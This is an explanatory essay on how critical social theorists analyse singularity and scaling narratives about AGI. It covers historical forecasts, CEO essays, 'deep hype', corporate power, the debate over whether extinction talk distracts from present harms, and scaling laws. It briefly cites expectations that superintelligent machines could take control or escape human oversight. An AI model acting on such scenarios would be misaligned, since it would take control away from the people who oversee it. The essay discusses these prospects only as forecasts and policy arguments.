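# Critical social theory on the singularity and scaling: critiques of the stories told about artificial general intelligence

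## What are the singularity and scaling stories, and who criticises them?

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history after which machine intelligence drives change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most current versions predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, will come first, followed by superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Since about 2020, many people in the AI industry have also predicted that training larger models on more data with more computing power will lead to AGI. Critical social theory asks how ideas and institutions sustain domination, with the aim of ending it. Its practitioners treat these predictions partly as claims about machines and partly as statements that particular people make to particular audiences, with money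 and authority at stake.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of the singularity is older than the computer. In *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis on the ideology behind the singularity, Stephens (2015) traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams. In the early twentieth century, Adams proposed a formula for the acceleration of progress based on how much coal a society burns, and arrived at the year 2025. In 1951, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon exceed human powers and that people should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

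The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

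Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the intelligence explosion its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) took the word from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating progress, but redefined it around superhuman intellect. He described the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded". He listed four routes to it: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. All but the biological route depended largely on better hardware, and from the hardware trend Vinge concluded that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that nobody could stop it, because advances in automation are so valuable economically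 and militarily that banning them only ensures that someone else gets there first. But he acknowledged that if engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, hardware would level off in the early 2000s and no computer or network would ever wake up.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the forecast into a general law of history. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) argues that technological change is exponential and that people miss this because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He put the work of the brain at about 10 quadrillion calculations per second and expected hardware with that capacity to cost around $1,000 by 2020. For the software, he expected brain scanning to reveal the brain's own methods by the mid-2020s, which would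 allow human-level AI by the end of that decade. He predicted the singularity for 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, reconstructs that date and finds that it rests largely on extrapolating hardware progress, together with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped most of the rest of the singularity story. He avoided the word "singularity" because of its "techno-utopian connotations", did not rely on growth curves, and treated the explosion as a possible threat to human survival. He also noted, as sceptics like to, that since the 1940s forecasters had often predicted human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date had receded by a year every year.

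The word "singularity" has several meanings. Vinge used it for a limit on foresight, and Kurzweil for a period of very rapid change in which people merge with their technology. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses it as the common name for Good's intelligence explosion. A criticism of one meaning may not apply to the others. For example, Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes the singularity as a "benevolent" merger of human and machine intelligence. This fits Kurzweil's meaning but not Vinge's, since Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

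### How scale became the route

None of these writers expected enlarging one kind of program to be enough. Good foresaw "vast artificial neural circuitry", but thought that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, and Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain's methods. Bostrom discussed neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, as one technique among many. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an intelligence explosion but suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight".

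Neural networks then had several successes. Bostrom had observed that programs for the board game Go were improving by about one amateur grade a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. In 2016 AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind had built around deep neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported a scaling law, in which a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power grow. The same year the company introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor and could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples in its instructions. ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in November 2022.

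The older writers had a hardware trend and an unsolved software problem, but now it seemed that a firm could make progress on the software problem by buying more hardware. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, combined the two stories in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), an essay that predicted a leap in prosperity and credited it to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which had improved predictably with scale. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compared that essay with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published within weeks of it. Amodei's essay is much more hedged and, at about ten thousand words, roughly ten times as long. Barkett reads both essays as presenting AGI as historically inevitable and each writer's own firm as indispensable to making it go well.

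### Four claims in one story

Told as a single story, these predictions contain four claims, and a person can accept any one of them while doubting others.

1. AGI is possible. All the futurists above accept this, although Vinge allowed that the philosophical arguments against machine minds might turn out to be right.
2. Scale leads to AGI. This is the newest claim, and the Singularity Institute's position shows that belief in an intelligence explosion does not require it.
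3. AGI comes soon. Good's date has passed, Vinge's window closes in 2030, and Kurzweil's deadline for human-level AI falls at about the same time. Bostrom stressed how little anyone knew about the timeline.
4. A fast takeoff follows, takeoff being the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening, whereas Kurzweil left some fifteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. Bostrom took a fast or moderate takeoff seriously without ruling out a slow one, as Brundage notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of the book. The research organisation Forethought restated the worry more recently: in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* its researchers expect challenges to arrive on a timescale far shorter than human institutions can handle.

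Evidence about one of these claims is often weak evidence about the others. Good's prediction for the twentieth century was wrong, which counts against his timing but not against the mechanism he proposed. Showing that exponential trends eventually flatten weakens the case for Kurzweil's 2045 date, but Bostrom deliberately did not base his argument on such trends. Larger models could also keep improving until they reach AGI and then improve only as fast as companies can build data centres, so the scaling claim could be true without a fast takeoff.

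### Ideology, reification and performativity

Critical social theorists bring three concepts to such claims, the first of which is ideology. They use the word for ideas that make an arrangement that benefits some people look natural, necessary or good for everyone, and so help it to last. The divine right of kings is an example, because a subject who believes that God chose the king has no reason to ask who else might rule. Theorists disagree about whether an idea must be false to count as ideology. With AI, they are mainly suspicious of talk of inevitability. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, objects that hopeful and fearful futurists alike tend to presume that general AI is coming, and to picture it evolving independently of human political and economic agendas. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, extend the complaint to the critics. In their view, some critical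 scholarship is also fatalistic, because it presents the harms of AI as so deeply embedded that trying to govern it looks futile.

Reification is the treatment of a relation between people as a thing with a life of its own. For example, a tenant may hear that "the market" has put up the rent, when landlords, lenders, planners and other tenants did it between them. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács wrote of commodities that "a relation between people takes on the character of a thing", and *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, an essay in Compact magazine, applies the passage to large language models. The essay builds on the work of political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argue that these models create social relations between their users and the people who wrote the training text. People see an autonomous agent instead of a rearrangement of a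 very large number of other people's sentences.

The essayist also uses reification to explain why "awake" computers, one of Vinge's four routes, displaced the other three, arguing that this version hides human labour most completely. A more mundane explanation is that neural networks improved much faster than brain implants or genetic enhancement, and forecasters tend to extend whatever is improving. The concept of reification also doesn't establish what the machines can do, because a system built entirely from the products of human labour can still act in ways that no human chose.

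Performativity is the way a description or forecast helps to bring about what it describes. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers came to plan by this "law". Each set its targets on the assumption that its rivals would keep up, and so together they kept the rate going. Kurzweil himself headed a section of his book "Moore's Law: Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?" But the forecast was only part of the cause, because engineers still had to find a way to make each smaller transistor, and they would have failed if it had been physically impossible.

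### Three kinds of critique

Critics of the singularity and scaling stories make three kinds of objection, often in the same article, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One objection is that the story is false. Grba, an artist and researcher, argues that nobody knows whether computation can reproduce human intelligence, and that Bostrom describes what a superintelligent program might do without explaining how it would come to exist. The second claim is too strong, because Bostrom's second chapter is about the paths that might lead to human-level machines. Objections of this kind depend on technical evidence, and new systems can overturn them.

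Another objection is that the story serves someone's interests. Barkett grants that talk of inevitability can support a company's valuation, and that humanitarian language can help the company manage the risk of regulation. To support this objection, a critic has to show who gains, and that the gain helps to explain why people tell the story or why it spreads. This would not show that the story is false. For example, a drug company profits from the belief that its drug works, which is a reason to want independent trials, but the drug may still work.

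The remaining objection is that the story has effects whether or not it is true. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all of them presented AI as inevitable. The study argued that such promises lock governments in, because investments require returns and promises have to be fulfilled. Showing such effects requires evidence of what people did because of the story and would not have done otherwise, which close reading cannot provide. Barkett, who relies on close reading, concedes this limit, since analysing two essays can show how they work as rhetoric but not whether anyone believed them.

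### The critics

Political economists, many of them Marxists, ask who owns AI systems, whose labour goes into them and who profits. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other, look at the visions of the future that firms and governments promote. Barkett, Oldenburg and Papyshev all draw on this field. Feminist and race-critical writers ask whose minds and bodies set the standard for intelligence and who is harmed in building it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is one of them. She and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the race for AGI to seven interlocking ideologies, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts. Queer theorists study the norms that make some lives and futures look normal and others deviant. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) points out that this work is no more limited to queer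 people than feminism is to women. Writers in utopian studies ask what images of a better society do for the people who hold them. Stephens's thesis belongs partly here, since Stephens reads the singularity both as a projection of late capitalism and as related to the end of history that Marx himself expected.

The critics disagree about how capable AI is. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, classed every existing system, including large language models, as "domain-specific" and denied that such models have any understanding or knowledge. The classification was already a poor fit for a single model that could translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems, and it does not fit the models of 2026. Farrell and Shalizi compare large models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which have changed the world a good deal, and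 reject only the idea that the models are self-motivated agents in the making. Ryan Madson, in *Lo-fi & Pinkscale*, treats the singularity as a real prospect and fears that it will amplify present inequality, racism and sexism. Rapid progress in AI therefore counts against Rehak's objection and makes Madson's more urgent.

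## How does a story about future AI change the present, and who gains?

Put together, the critics' accounts of how the AGI story changes the present describe a mechanism with five steps:

1. The head of an AI company, or someone else with standing, publishes a vision of what AGI will do.
2. Investors and officials start to treat the vision as likely, or as too likely to ignore.
3. They act on it. Investors put in money, and governments offer contracts, land, electricity or lighter rules.
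4. Researchers follow the money, so other kinds of AI, and other ways of dealing with the same problems, lose support.
5. With few alternatives in sight, the vision looks inevitable, and the next one meets less resistance.

The first three steps came close together in January 2025, at the launch of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Masayoshi Son, whose firm SoftBank was one of the main backers, told a press conference with President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that such promises motivated Stargate and helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed that spring. The ban is the weaker example because it did not become law. Talk of AGI may have won it support in the House, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July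 2025.

It is also hard to tell whether investors were funding the vision of AGI or the product. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest funding round by any private technology company. Both deals came after the release of ChatGPT, which investors could try. Microsoft's earlier investment of $1 billion, in 2019, is better evidence for the critics, because OpenAI then had almost nothing to sell except the prospect of AGI.

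The evidence is thinnest for the fourth step. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, claims that researchers who might have worked on explainable AI, or on AI for social purposes, instead join laboratories that enlarge language models. O'Sullivan also claims that universities set up AI safety centres because industry money is there. This is plausible, but *The Politics Of Superintelligence* gives no figures. A boom can draw people away from neighbouring fields, but it can also bring in students and money that those fields would never have had. Figures on grants and doctoral topics before and after 2022 would help show which has happened.

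A story about future AI can also win a government's belief and money without coming true. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of the technology industry, gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI. Its backers hoped for new military capabilities and feared Japanese dominance, but the programme did not meet its own goals.

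### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Critics often describe the first and last steps using the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries, which comes from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies. She and Sang-Hyun Kim defined these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people expect to reach through science and technology. In their early cases, governments attached similar nuclear reactors to different visions of what their countries should become. The United States government promoted nuclear power under the slogan "Atoms for Peace", while South Korea's leaders made it part of a story about national development.

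An imaginary combines a forecast with a judgement about how people ought to live. Unlike a private hope, it has to be expressed publicly and repeatedly by people with institutions behind them. Barkett points out that a prediction of universal prosperity carries weight when it comes from the head of the company building the system, but would not if it came from an anonymous blogger. Once an imaginary is established, the people who share it stop noticing its assumptions. They rarely debate whether to pursue the future it describes, only how fast.

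Jasanoff and Kim later extended the concept from states to corporations. Barkett defends the extension by arguing that a chief executive's essay to humanity, like a government's science policy, determines what people expect and who they think should be in charge. But a private company is accountable mainly to its investors, whereas voters can remove a government that promotes a bad future.

Jasanoff's definition is demanding, and writers on AI don't always follow it. A vision that only its author holds is not an imaginary, so Barkett treats the company essays as attempts to create one. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the term more loosely. They compared three texts: a statement of the problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a "techno-optimist" manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works.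 The first text predicts human extinction, which is not a desirable future, although its plan for an international "off switch" might count as one.

Their comparison also complicates the idea that one vision has shut out the rest. Andreessen wants as much acceleration as possible, the first institute wants to halt or tightly restrict the most advanced AI, and the second wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. All three positions are well known. If the companies' imaginary crowds out alternatives, it does so among people who control money and law, so critics have to look for the effect there.

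### Two essays by two chief executives

Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary*, the closest reading so far of how such a vision is written, finds the same four rhetorical moves in Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

The most interesting move is self-exemption, in which a writer criticises prophets and then makes prophecies too. Amodei opens by explaining why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI. He did not want to sound like a propagandist, he disliked leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi baggage" of uploaded minds and space travel. He then forecasts the end of most infectious disease, a doubling of the human lifespan and an "eternal 1991", a lasting worldwide victory for liberal democracy. Altman does this in one sentence, where he concedes that the story will not be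 entirely positive and then turns to the size of the upside.

Any careful writer admits doubts before making a strong claim, so Barkett needs a way to tell self-exemption from ordinary hedging. Barkett's test is whether the admission narrows the claims that follow. Barkett thinks the admission in Amodei's preface does not, but Amodei's essay as a whole gives a mixed result. It lists five things that would slow even a very intelligent machine, including the speed of physical experiments, the shortage of data and the constraints that people impose. Amodei uses them to explain why he expects roughly a tenfold acceleration in biology, or 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. But he also says he is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period, so the limits don't restrict his claims very much.

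The second move is to present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age in two sentences, and he sums up decades of rival research programmes and huge investments as "deep learning worked", leaving out anyone's decisions. Amodei applies the idea to politics, writing that humanity was already heading for democracy and the rule of law and that AI could get it there sooner. His claim is weaker than Barkett's label suggests, since he says that this holds "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

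The third move is to admit a risk and then present it as part of the good news. Altman's paragraph on lost jobs ends with the lamplighter, a trade that nobody now misses. The fourth is to make the company seem indispensable without advertising it. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the firm. Amodei names Anthropic only twice. He gives more prominence to people in poor countries, as beneficiaries, and suggests that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's present income per head within a decade. Barkett objects that those people have no part in deciding what companies build, how fast, or at what risk.

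Barkett concludes that the companies' position produces the pattern, but two texts can establish only that the pattern exists in those texts. Barkett reasons that OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with every reason to sound different, yet their leaders sound alike. Barkett allows that imitation, coordination or market pressure may explain part of this. A simpler explanation is that both men had seen much the same experimental results and drawn much the same conclusion. To separate these causes, a researcher would need a company in a similar position whose leader writes differently, and Barkett has no such case.

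The critique also risks treating any text as support. Altman's brief concession can be read as brushing risk aside, and Amodei's long one as a deeper commitment to the vision. Later documents would be a fairer test, especially if readers set the criteria before reading them. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that the good outcome "is not guaranteed" and raises the question of who will hold power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposes the concentration of power in a few companies, governments or individuals. These statements fit poorly with a story in which history has already settled the future. But *Built for broad benefit* also restates OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, which leaves the company at the centre.

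### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests why investors have stayed enthusiastic about AGI for so long. Ordinary hype ends when a product falls short of expectations, buyers are disappointed and investors withdraw their money. The paper proposes that AGI is a case of "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date. Nobody can check that promise now, so the disappointment that would end an ordinary boom never comes.

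Uncertainty about AGI helps sustain its promise. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds, of which four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Each gives promoters some freedom in what they promise. A loose definition of AGI, for example, lets people with very different hopes support the same project. OpenAI tells the public that AGI should benefit all of humanity, while its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit.

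Venture capitalists back companies that lose money, hoping that a few will grow enormously and pay for the failures, so a vast, vague promise attracts them more than a modest, exact one. Entrepreneurs make the promise concrete with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, which are descriptions of a technology that does not yet exist. These circulate in research papers, demonstrations and testimony to legislators, where audiences take them for technical knowledge. These fictions can work through fear as well as hope. Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers identity checks and payments for a world full of AI, so he sells both the disruption and a remedy for it.

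The account explains well why a loose definition of AGI is useful, but it assumes too much elsewhere. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but engineers often describe machines that do not exist yet, and if they later build one, the description was a plan. The claim that deep hype often proceeds "without delivering tangible progress" fits the AI of 2026 poorly.

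Some of the promises also have dates, so anyone can check them when the time comes. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that the dates shift with funding cycles and the need to look like the leader. O'Sullivan finds it suspicious that AGI is always five to twenty years away, which is near enough to justify investment and far enough to postpone accountability. If shifting and stable forecasts both count as signs of the same commercial motive, neither is much evidence for it. Comparing the forecasts with a list of funding rounds would provide better evidence.

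The Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause in AI development on 22 March 2023, nearly eight weeks before Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May. Belsunces Gonçalves mistakenly places the letter six days after the testimony. The error matters for any claim that one statement set off the other, because the wave of alarm that spring did not begin with Altman's testimony.

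### The argument about power

Money is the simplest thing to gain from a story about AGI. Several critics think that authority is the larger prize.

Davis makes the most sweeping argument. He builds on Joshua Barkan's work on corporate sovereignty, which starts from the law. A state creates corporations and gives them many of the rights of citizens without the matching duties, and they use those rights to weaken the state they still depend on. Davis wants to extend the idea beyond law by treating the sovereign as whoever sets the conditions under which everyone else must live. He thinks technology companies are coming close to this, because people increasingly need their phones, search engines and platforms to work, shop or take part in politics.

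Davis treats the singularity, by which he means the merger of people with machines, as the wish that drives the project. He points to Google's founding of Calico, a company meant to "solve" death, and to Peter Thiel's investments in cryonics. A corporation already outlives its members, and an executive who could do the same would never have to pass on wealth or control. Davis thinks that this, combined with schemes for floating settlements and private cities, could lead to companies that no government can tax or regulate, though he calls this possible, not probable.

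The part of Davis's argument about immortality is weak now. Companies raise money for AGI from investors who want a return within their lifetimes, and Amodei lists uploaded minds among the ideas he wants to avoid. The part about dependence is easier to test because it does not rely on anyone's secret wishes. If a government could not replace a company's models within a year, or relied on the company too much to enforce its laws against it, Davis would have a case even if nobody involved had heard of the singularity.

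Researchers at the AI Now Institute call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" in policy debates. Their example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, and that building data centres is the better bet because AGI might solve it. Unlike promoters of earlier technological fixes, promoters of AGI can wait until the machine exists to explain how it would solve the problem.

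Simple arithmetic shows why such an argument is hard to answer. Suppose a sum of money would do an amount of good *B* if a government spent it directly on flood defences or clean power. Suppose spending it on AI instead would raise the probability of AGI by Δ*p*, and AGI would do an amount of good *V*. Spending on AI does more expected good whenever Δ*p* × *V* is greater than *B*. If *V* includes a cure for every disease and an end to climate change, it is so large that even a tiny Δ*p* puts AI ahead of any hospital or sea wall, and nobody can measure Δ*p*.

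The sum leaves out the possibility that AGI does great harm, which the same Δ*p* would multiply. It also leaves out the possibility that the benefits never reach the people who gave up the sea wall, or reach them too late. A good estimate of Δ*p* could still favour spending on AI, but without one, the size of the promised benefit cannot settle the question.

According to the AI Now Institute, the promise of artificial general intelligence also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have demanded a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools. But when the discussion turns to AI transforming all work, they are treated as people it will happen to, while AI engineers are treated as authorities on medicine and education. The institute argues that governments put off regulation because the AI race seems to have its own momentum, even as they help it along.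 It describes the American government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's chief enabler. In its account, the benefit goes mostly to the few companies that already control computing power and data.

O'Sullivan adds the role of fear. A leader who warns that AI may end humanity while also building it becomes what he calls a reluctant guardian, whom the public must trust because the danger is so great. His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman, and within days he was back and most of the board was gone. OpenAI was founded to put humanity before profit and had given its board the power to dismiss him, but that power was of little use against the staff and the largest investor together.

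The episode doesn't support O'Sullivan's stronger claim that talk of superintelligence is "neither accidental nor benign" and does "very intentional political work". His own account of the history counts against it. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle and Bostrom developed the worry about it long before anyone could sell a language model. Commercial interest therefore can't explain where the story came from, although it may explain why it spread after about 2015.

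Financial interest could shape what AI leaders say about AGI without anybody lying. Suppose a hundred people want to start AI companies and hold a range of honest opinions about AGI. Investors looking for enormous returns will tend to fund the ones who expect it soon. A few years later, the heads of the leading companies will all be sincere believers, and a newspaper that interviews them will find that they agree. This version of the interest explanation is more modest than O'Sullivan's and much easier to defend. It gives a reason to discount the agreement among those leaders, but their technical arguments need a separate answer.

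### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

O'Sullivan also makes the most common complaint about fear of superintelligence, that it takes attention from people whom AI is hurting now. His examples are warehouse workers who take their orders from an algorithm, and content moderators who watch violent material so that a filter can learn to recognise it. *Nature* made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers.

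*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into several causal claims. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. The cause may run the other way, since ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the pace of development that followed made people worry. Another is that more investment means less attention to present harms. That does not follow, because a company with many customers has reason to worry about any present harm that damages its brand. The paper takes more seriously the claim that executives who oppose regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves could well draw attention away from current harms.

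Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect readers. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

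The headlines about extinction modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall in response. In the first study, the headlines also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms, by 0.18 points. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

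One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, indistinguishable from zero. Its reported figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so the earlier result was probably due to chance or to the different way the second study asked its questions.

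This is good evidence about what individuals say shortly after reading five headlines, but some have drawn broader conclusions from it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's summary, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A reader can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a minister has limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, rightly concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, research funding and the attention of regulators.

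The evidence that concern about superintelligence distracts governments from present harms is mixed. O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its firmest duties on developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that the European Union's AI Act concentrates on present harms and was partly influenced by the critics. Showing distraction would require an example of something a government dropped or delayed because officials were busy with superintelligence. Britain's taskforce had its own budget, and there is no clear sign that labour inspection was cut to pay for it.

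One document does support the critics. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called for public oversight of superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes them as adding that regulators should not "water down the focus" by applying similar standards to technology far below that bar. Everything OpenAI was then selling fell below it. Their reason may have been sound, since rules suited to a superintelligence would make no sense for a spelling checker. But they were also asking for strict control of a future product and lighter treatment of their current ones, as the distraction claim would predict of a company.

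### When companies ask for limits

Two events in November 2026 seem to conflict with the view that commercial interest explains talk of superintelligence. On 30 November, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. They argued that people might be unable to control a system far beyond human understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. A week earlier, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry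 Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) had described a possible yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

The other event was a leak, which Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some wanted training to stop. Others were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. A company that makes its money by selling access to models does not obviously gain when its own staff say the models are unsafe to release.

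The critics' earlier writings suggest how they would answer. A limit on every laboratory hurts the leaders least, because it stops rivals from overtaking them. Like the 2023 proposal, it leaves today's products alone if it applies only to systems well above human ability. It may also head off stricter laws. Barkett could point out that the people warning against a dangerous ambition are once again those best placed to pursue it. As for the leak, calling a product "too dangerous to release" flatters it, and the AI Now Institute had already argued that warnings of extinction encourage people to buy AI by making it look all-powerful.

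Each of these points is reasonable, but if racing ahead and proposing to slow down both serve the companies, then explaining their positions by their interests no longer rules anything out. O'Sullivan faces a further difficulty. The democratic measures he would like to see include international limits on the most dangerous research and a duty to demonstrate safety before deployment, and Altman and Brockman's proposal resembles both. He would have to object to who sets the limits and who can enforce them, which is a narrower complaint than the one in his essay.

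The readings predict different conduct. If the proposal mainly protects OpenAI's position, its leaders would favour a limit above anything they expect to build soon, let the companies choose how to measure it, and lobby against laws that would give an outside body the same powers. They would also let the limit lapse once it threatened revenue, as the mission gave way in November 2023. If they mean what they wrote, they would accept a limit that blocks a model they already have, let outsiders inspect that model, and keep to the limit for at least a while when a competitor refuses. Their motives are probably mixed, so the evidence to look for is what they do when safety starts to cost the company money.

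The way the employees made their disclosure offers some evidence about their motives. People who want to advertise a model usually do so under their own names and with the company's help, whereas these employees spoke to a reporter about a dispute inside their firms. The disclosure could still work as advertising, since investors might pay more for a company with a frightening model, but that would not show that the employees intended it. One could test what the employees believe by watching whether they resign, refuse work or give evidence to regulators when doing so hurts them, and whether their employers try to stop them.

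## Is scale a finding, a business strategy or a way of organising people?

Perplexity, the measure used in OpenAI's proposal for limits, comes from the same research that made scale the industry's main plan. Researchers found a regularity in their experiments, and companies then planned their spending around it. Some critics accept the regularity but object to the plan. Others think scale is also a way of treating people that is much older than computing.

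### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers measure its errors by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of 10, which means it does as well as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

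Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of one basic design, the transformer. The smallest had 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, and the largest had 1.5 billion. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along a power law as the researchers increased the parameters, the data or the compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training. For compute, the law is:

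*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute, assuming the researchers divide it optimally between a larger model and longer training. *C*₀ is a constant they fitted to their results, and it has no deeper meaning because it depends on how a program splits text into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The matching formulas for parameters and data have exponents of 0.076 and 0.095, and each holds only while the other ingredients are plentiful.

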